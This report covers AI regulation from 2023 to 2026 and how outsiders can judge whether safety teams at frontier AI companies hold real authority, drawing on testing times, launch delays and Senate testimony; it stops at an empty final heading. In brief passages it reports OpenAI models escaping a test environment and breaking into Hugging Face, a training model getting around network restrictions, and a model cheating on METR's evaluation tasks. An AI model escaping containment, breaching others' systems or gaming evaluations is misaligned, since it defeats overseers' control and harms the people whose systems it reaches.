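# Regulation and the influence of safety teams at frontier AI companies, 2023–2026

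## Regulation and AI safety teams since 2023

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own models. A safety team has standing when it can change a decision. Its standing may come from holding a veto, reporting to a senior executive, controlling staff or computing power, having enough time to run its tests, or having access to the board. Managers are free to ignore a team that has none of these, though it can still publish research.

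Binding federal rules for frontier models looked plausible in the United States from May 2023, when senators began to question AI executives in public hearings, until the presidential election of November 2024 (the momentum period). After the election, the White House withdrew existing requirements and opposed state AI laws (the federal retreat). In July 2026, incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, revived the prospect of binding rules, and Congress, state officials and voters added to the pressure for them (the return of pressure). Over the same years, frontier AI companies founded, reorganized and dissolved safety teams and rewrote their safety policies. It is hard to establish whether politics caused those changes, because competition, investment and internal conflicts were changing at the same time.

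### What safety teams do

Safety work falls into roughly four kinds. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Safeguards staff build protections around the model, such as filters for dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse and defenses against theft of the model. Before a release, launch reviewers compare the test results with the thresholds in the company's frontier safety framework, a document that specifies which safeguards each dangerous capability triggers. They then recommend going ahead, adding protections or waiting. The company then usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

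Other departments do related work. Policy staff deal with governments and lobby them. Lawyers interpret the company's duties and limit its liability. Trust-and-safety staff enforce the rules for users and moderate content. These roles overlap with those of safety teams (a filter for questions about nerve agents could belong to a safeguards team or to trust and safety), but the distinction matters because a company can respond to a new law by hiring lawyers as well as by listening to its researchers.

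### The leverage argument

Suppose a safety researcher wants three more weeks to test a model. The delay costs money now, and her only argument for it is her judgment that the model may be dangerous. If managers expect a law requiring such tests, she can also argue that a regulator will force the company to do them later if it doesn't do them now. She loses that second argument once managers stop expecting the law.

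A small inequality shows what has to hold. Let *c* be the cost of the delay, and *b* whatever the tests are worth to managers for reasons unrelated to law, such as nervous customers, fear of an accident or personal conviction. Let *p* be the probability that managers give to a binding rule, *L* the loss if the rule finds the company unprepared, and *s* the share of that loss that the safety team's work would avert. Managers who reason this way grant the request when

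*c* < *b* + *p* × *s* × *L*.

The regulatory part is a product, so it is close to zero if either *p* or *s* is, however large the fine. Managers have to believe the threat, so a bill with no path to passage changes little. The safety team also has to be the group that can meet the rule. If the law requires auditors to examine tests and question the people who ran them, lawyers cannot satisfy it alone. If it requires only a published policy, a good compliance department may be enough, in which case the researchers gain little even if the law is certain to pass.

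Managers must also connect the researcher's request with the coming rule, and they may not. They can instead spend the money on lobbying to make the rule less likely or its penalties lighter. The threat of regulation may then enlarge the policy department without strengthening the safety team.

If the argument is right, a safety team's standing should change when expectations of regulation change, which can be a year before a law takes effect or the morning after an election. The effect can also differ between companies. Where *b* is large, a team can keep its standing after the threat of regulation has gone.

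### The three periods

The momentum period produced several promises, one federal order and a state bill that came close to becoming law.

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House, among them to test models for serious risks before release.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government.
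- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- 21 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including all five frontier companies, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047.

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the most concrete threat of regulation in the period. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents, and the state attorney general could have sued them for violations. The frontier companies were divided over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it five weeks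 before the 2024 presidential election, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Expectations of regulation had therefore already fallen when Donald Trump won.

During the federal retreat Washington removed duties while California, New York and the European Union added them.

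- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply, with a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show compliance.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects employees who report dangers.
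- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a frontier-safety law that takes effect in January 2027.

The return of pressure has not yet produced a federal statute.

- 23 July 2026: Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on safety controls.
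- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

### Washington against the states

The main federal effort to retreat from AI regulation was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, but Congress repeatedly declined to pass it. After the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI rules, House Republicans considered putting one into the annual defense bill and then pulled back, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. The next plan was to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described as a third attempt.

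The administration turned to executive action instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

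Butler may well be right on the law, but the campaign had effects without a court ruling. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill that called for public safety plans, incident reports and a right to sue for whistleblowers. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court. However, the act dealt with algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. New York and California kept passing laws on frontier models in the same months.

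So only the threat of federal regulation receded. A frontier company operating in California and Europe had more binding duties in early 2026 than in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the leverage argument. If safety teams did lose standing after the 2024 election, either managers feared federal regulation more than Californian or European regulation, or they expected federal preemption to override the state laws, or the loss had little to do with regulation.

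### The order of spring 2026

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI safety hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026) reported. He signed another version of the order twelve days later.

The order responded to concerns about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. It was voluntary, and *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a clause that said it could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Who persuaded Trump to drop it is disputed. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (AFP, in Gulf News) cites press reports that Trump's former AI adviser David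 Sacks called him that morning. The *Washington Post* also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which Musk and Meta denied.

Sacks had reportedly begun to worry the night before that the voluntary review could one day become mandatory. His worry is an opponent's version of the leverage argument, since even a review without legal force can lead people to expect a binding one.

The order of 2 June lets the government vet models for up to a month, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). It also rules out mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it does not require companies to share information about new models. Biden's order had required the largest developers to hand over test results. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but said the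 administration had discovered a need to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (Fortune, 2026). Some federal interest in frontier models had therefore revived before the July incidents, but compliance was voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Licensed auditors would have visited every six months with full access to records, personnel and systems, and penalties would have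 run to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers could have met these terms only by relying on the people who run their tests.

In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year bar on state laws about how developers build models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum.

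Obernolte and Trahan then broke up the draft, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. It keeps the draft's audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, it barred states from imposing new duties in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of that bar by preserving state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the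 end of November.

### The Accord and the midterms

Before the election, the White House had tried a lighter measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Kumari's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of control: technical controls and monitoring, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports.

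The pledge's provision for an internal team bears most directly on the standing of safety staff. Companies are to empower the team to check whether their controls work and to make sure that failures are fixed. On paper, the team also has a line to the board, which many safety researchers have lacked. But the signatories choose their own auditors and methods, and no one can enforce the pledge. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Musk compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework". The pledge leaves room for later laws to adopt its measures, so its effect on managers may depend on whether they expect Congress to do so.

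The midterms made that more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is limited evidence of demand for frontier-safety rules, because the question combined AI with data centers, and many voters' complaints about data centers concern electricity bills and land. An Annenberg survey from earlier in the year provides more direct evidence, with 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

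Trump keeps his veto, and the new Congress does not convene until January 2027. States may well act before Congress does. Democrats flipped six governorships and gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue an AI company under ordinary consumer-protection law without a new statute.

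## How outsiders can tell whether a safety team has authority

Safety teams win or lose most of their arguments in internal meetings, so outsiders have to infer a team's authority from public evidence, some kinds of which are much better than others.

### What interviews show about power inside companies

The closest inside view comes from research on a related group, the responsible-AI staff whom large technology companies hired to check products for bias and other harms. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but few ethics staff could require a change. Product managers controlled money and schedules, so they could leave a recommendation unaddressed if it threatened a launch date. One former engineer said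 that no vice president would back the team against "somebody's product launch".

Staff who wanted to slow a product down often had to prove with numbers that the harm would cost more than the fix. An intern whose job was to find such proof doubted he had seen any. Staff who got results relied on personal relationships, raised problems early and presented them as product quality problems. Reorganizations broke those relationships, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

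Published principles and organization charts are weak evidence of a safety team's power because daily practice can differ from formal policy, a gap sociologists call decoupling. The interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it carried fines. They also wanted regulation for its clarity, since engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Unlike the threat of legislation, a law that sets a standard could provide one.

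These findings apply to frontier safety teams only by analogy. The interviewees worked mostly on fairness, at companies with about 6,000 employees or more, and many of those who declined to talk cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### Eight indicators in order of directness

| Indicator | What it measures | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| A delayed or cancelled launch | Whether a safety objection beat a commercial interest | The name of whoever asked for the delay, and the test result behind it |
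| A formal veto or advisory role | Whether managers must obey the team, or only hear it | A case in which reviewers refused and the company complied |
| The reporting line | Who can back the team in a dispute | An executive siding with the team against a product group |
| Compute and headcount | What the company will spend | Actual allocations over several quarters |
| Time for tests | Whether results arrive early enough to matter | Outside testers' dates of access, and a list of the tests the company dropped |
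| Punctual system cards | Whether the company finishes its safety report before it sells the model | Outside testers' own reports |
| Departures and leavers' accounts | How some of the staff judged their influence | Documents, or matching accounts from people who stayed |
| Executives' statements | What the company wants the public to expect | Later spending, delays or contracts |

### Delays and vetoes

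The best evidence that a safety team has authority is a delay that sets the company back, because managers have given up something they wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites two examples, a pause in internal training and the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause began after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

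Even so, the safety team may not have caused the pause. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by early September Alabama was investigating OpenAI over the breach. Lawyers or executives could have stopped the training for their own reasons. Governments can also slow a launch. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. Anthropic's six-week delay in training new models may be clearer evidence of a safety team's influence, since the company told TechCrunch that it made the decision independently of any safety incident, but this does not show who inside Anthropic pressed for the delay.

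An on-time launch also doesn't show whether a safety team has authority. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its leaders agreed with the team testing the model to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The team could therefore have changed which model OpenAI launched, but probably not the date, and outsiders would have seen no delay whichever version came out.

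A formal veto means little if reviewers can't use it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. But it says decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, so the company could bypass the group. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further. It said safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but called the most rigorous form of that documentation an aspiration.

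Written rules for stopping development have a similar weakness. After the Hugging Face breach, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. OpenAI paused some development for two weeks that summer. Outsiders could count this as evidence of a working veto only if they knew that the rule, rather than the publicity, triggered the pause.

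### Separate and embedded teams

A reporting line shows which executive can take up the team's case, though that executive may choose not to. A team's authority can also depend on one person and end when that person leaves the role. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". OpenAI reassigned him in 2024.

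People disagree about whether safety staff should have their own reporting line. OpenAI has moved some responsibility for safety closer to the researchers who build its models, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives the arguments on each side. An embedded researcher can catch a problem early, whereas a team that arrives at the end of development finds many important decisions already made. But a separate team can oppose people whose job is to make the model more capable, which embedded staff may find hard to do when their own colleagues want to launch.

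The interviews support embedding ethics staff in product teams when it comes to timing. Staff who saw a product at the design stage could change its direction, while those who saw it after training had to rush before the launch. Separate teams were also easy to ignore. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they knew of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one knew of such a team. A director at another company, which academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team.

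Embedding researchers does not by itself give them authority, however. If the product manager sets the schedule and the company promotes people for meeting launch targets, an embedded researcher can attend every meeting and still be overruled. A few interviewees described an arrangement that combined early involvement with authority, in which every product went through an assessment at the start of development and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. The most important factor is therefore whether someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date can stop the launch.

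The same test helps when a company dissolves a safety team, because the team's work may either end or move to other teams. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work continued across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance. Outsiders can partly check such a claim by looking at whether later system cards include the same evaluations and whether an identifiable person can still hold back a release.

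### Compute and headcount

Research on large models needs computing power, so the amount a safety team gets limits what it can find out. Company promises are a poor guide to that amount. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but never delivered it, according to sources cited in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The computing power a team actually receives can also mislead, because some alignment research makes a model more useful to customers as well. Headcounts can mislead too, because the company chooses whom to call safety staff.

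### Testing time at OpenAI

Testing time is the only indicator here with a series of published figures. They come from OpenAI, the nonprofit evaluator METR, the *Washington Post* report, and an April 2025 *Financial Times* report reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025).

| Model and release | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Testers' evaluations before release | *Financial Times* |
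| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks under a new protocol | *Washington Post* |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | Safety checks by some testers | *Financial Times* |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access before release | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | "Multiple weeks" | Attacks on the model's safeguards, and repairs | OpenAI |

The one-week figure for GPT-4o is the best supported, because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it. He said the week was enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". The figure excludes preparation, which included dry runs and booking human evaluators in several cities.

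The reported testing times, six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, come from unnamed sources. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that it had become less thorough. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR, which tested o3, had publicly described its evaluation as conducted "in a relatively short time". OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

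The apparent 26-fold drop in testing time between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from six months to one week, means little because the table compares one evaluator's access with a whole company's testing. Automation makes the comparison worse, since it can shorten a test without changing what is tested. If a test produces 2,000 answers and an expert can grade 50 a day, grading takes one expert 40 working days or 40 experts one day, while software may need an hour.

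Automation helps much less when testers do not know what they are looking for. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, and a one-week test might well have missed them. Testers also have to interpret the results. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR had to detect the cheating and decide how to treat it, and it did not consider any of the resulting figures robust.

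Dropped tests are better evidence than shorter testing periods, which greater efficiency could explain. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned (given extra training) for dangerous tasks such as work with viruses. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on near-final versions of its models and then updated them before release. OpenAI said the tested and released versions were "basically identical".

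In July 2026 the company said that GPT-5.6 had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with people attacking the model alongside large-scale automated tests. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the period was longer than six months.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that companies test their models for longer when the threat of regulation is greater. OpenAI finished testing GPT-4 before the momentum period began and rushed its tests of GPT-4o in the middle of that period. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition.

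### System cards and rewritten policies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries the date of the model's launch and includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In April 2025, by contrast, the company released GPT-4.1 without a card and explained that it was not a frontier model. A company that decides which models count can excuse itself from its own deadline. (Google had also released a leading model without a safety report that spring.)

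A card published on time can also mislead, because compliance staff can write up tests that never affected a decision. Outside evaluators provide a limited check. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

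A change to written policy is easy to date, but it may record a loss of power that happened earlier. In mid-April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that dropped the promise to test fine-tuned models. Days before, the *Financial Times* had reported that the company was barely keeping the promise and had never published such results for o1, a model released in 2024. Someone who relied on the document's date would place the change three months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and might attribute to politics a lapse that had begun before he took office.

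### Departures and statements

People who leave a safety team know things that outsiders do not, but they are not a representative sample of it. Suppose 20 members of a 100-person team think managers ignore them. If half of them leave, along with a tenth of the other 80, then 10 of the 18 people who left, or 56%, have that complaint, compared with 20% of the original team. Three senior people in safety and ethics roles left OpenAI within weeks of one another in summer 2026, and Tom's Guide rightly cautioned that no evidence tied their decisions to a shared disagreement.

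But a former employee who says nothing may be unhappy and barred by contract from saying so. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. People also leave for other reasons. One ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues quit because he expected to become the whistleblower if a product went wrong, with nothing to protect him. Former employees' accounts are most useful when they include a specific claim that the company then confirms, as happened with the claim that GPT-4o's tests were done in a single week.

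Executives' statements are the least useful evidence because they are so easy to make. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "safety has to become our top priority" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). California's lawsuit against the company, filed that November, alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development first (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Both the remark and the allegation are weak evidence of how much authority OpenAI's safety team has.

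A specific promise is more useful to outsiders because they can compare it with what the company then does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with four organizations. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.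 OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These restrictions matter more for judging a safety team's authority than for judging a model, because evaluators can study a model's behavior through its code and test results but would probably have to ask staff to find out whose objections managers overruled.

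## Sam Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, near the start of the momentum period, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. In May 2025, in the fourth month of Trump's second term, he agreed in Senate testimony that a government approval process would be "disastrous". The two answers don't show a simple reversal after the 2024 election, since OpenAI had opposed a concrete safety bill more than two months before the vote and was asking for mandatory audits again by 2026.

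### The licensing proposal of May 2023

Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate, before a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Blumenthal opened the hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", by expressing regret that Congress had failed to regulate social media. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry.

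John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed:

- an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away
- safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities that a model has to pass before release (one example was whether it can copy itself and escape)
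- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency

He had already told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked how licensing could work, Altman said he wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for those of 2023. OpenAI loosely describes AGI as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where to set the threshold. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. He also rejected a six-month pause in training and warned Peter Welch of Vermont that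 regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster.

A license on these terms would not have affected the products OpenAI was then selling, though it could have delayed later ones. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that there was no immediate sign of sweeping AI rules from Congress. Five weeks later, in his written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) began his reply to Kennedy by pointing out that many existing laws already applied to AI, and said OpenAI hoped to contribute to "a balanced approach".

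Still, Altman chose to ask for an agency when he could have taken IBM's position. Montgomery told the same senators that IBM did not want an agency and would rather see rules for particular uses of AI, and Graham pressed her hard on this.

### Lobbying in Europe

OpenAI was less welcoming to regulation that was already under way. In June 2023, *TIME* reported, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that officials should not treat a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 as "high risk" merely because someone could put it to a risky use. A high-risk label would have brought heavier duties. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

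Critics took this as proof that his testimony was insincere. The two positions are technically compatible, since he had told Hirono that existing models did not need a license and GPT-3 was weaker than those. Still, OpenAI asked for strict rules on models that did not yet exist, in a country with no bill near passage, while resisting rules on current models in the one jurisdiction about to adopt them.

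### SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was less strict than what Altman had proposed to Kennedy. It would not have required a license or state approval before release, though its safety protocols and outside audits resembled his other two ideas.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set rules for frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, which had called for a federal agency. But no federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI's position favored having no binding rule that year. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed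 it once there was an actual bill.

In July, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

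In September more than 100 current and former employees of the five frontier companies signed an open letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including easier access to biological weapons. The signatories from OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their present or former employer.

The letter is good evidence that some staff disagreed with their companies but poor evidence of how many, because the signatories were a small fraction of the companies' combined workforce, some had already left, and not all of them worked on safety. Its date matters more, because it shows that the split was public two months before the election. The federal retreat that followed was therefore not what led OpenAI to oppose SB 1047.

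### What Altman said in May 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate. He appeared before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Cruz opened by attacking European regulation and Biden's executive order.

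Altman proposed no regulation in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). He wrote about infrastructure, falling prices and American leadership, and said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office. Two years earlier, he had wanted AI at that stage to be licensed.

Altman used the word "disastrous" in reply to a leading question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, according to the hearing record in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The EU AI Act does not require developers to get government approval before they release a general-purpose model. Altman's explanation had little to do with safety tests. He talked about limits on training data, obstacles to building data centers and chip factories, and restrictions on products. Later he gave a more relevant example, saying that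 OpenAI's new features reached EU users late because of a long process before release.

Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" in response to a question about how the United States could stay ahead of China. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He endorsed a risk-based approach and told John Hickenlooper of Colorado that voluntary evaluations by outside experts were very important.

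By 2025, the committee, the majority party, and opinion within the parties had all changed. In 2023, Graham, a Republican, pressed Altman to accept a license. In 2025, Schatz said he knew of nobody, even among Democrats, who was proposing European-style approval before release. A witness who wanted to please senators of either party had little reason to bring up licensing.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

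By July 2026 OpenAI had moved partway back toward supporting regulation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and asked for federal requirements as well. He called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until they add up to a national standard. Two years earlier, Kwon had told Wiener to leave regulation to the federal government.

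| Issue | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 | Lehane, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release a model | A revocable federal license for the most capable models | "Disastrous" | No mention of a license |
| Tests and standards | Government standards, with tests a model must pass | Industry works out standards, which government may then adopt | Federal government leads testing of the most advanced models |
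| Outside scrutiny | Required independent audits | Support for voluntary outside evaluation | Required independent audits |
| Role for government | "Critical" | Some policy is good, but it can easily go too far | Democratic governments should make the critical decisions |

The clearest change is that Altman proposed licensing in 2023 but not in 2025. OpenAI supported outside scrutiny throughout. Altman's 2025 answer was to a question about voluntary evaluations, so it does not establish that he had given up on mandatory ones. OpenAI changed direction twice on standards. In 2025 Altman was the only one of the four witnesses who did not answer yes when asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set them. He said, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful. A year later Lehane wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which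 is part of NIST, to evaluate advanced models and help prevent harm before it happens.

Lehane wanted states to keep to published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He thought federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. California and New York had already passed their laws, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, and it stood to gain if other states copied them instead of writing stricter ones. His request for mandatory federal audits and whistleblower protections was a larger concession, because no federal statute yet required either.

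### Three explanations for the change

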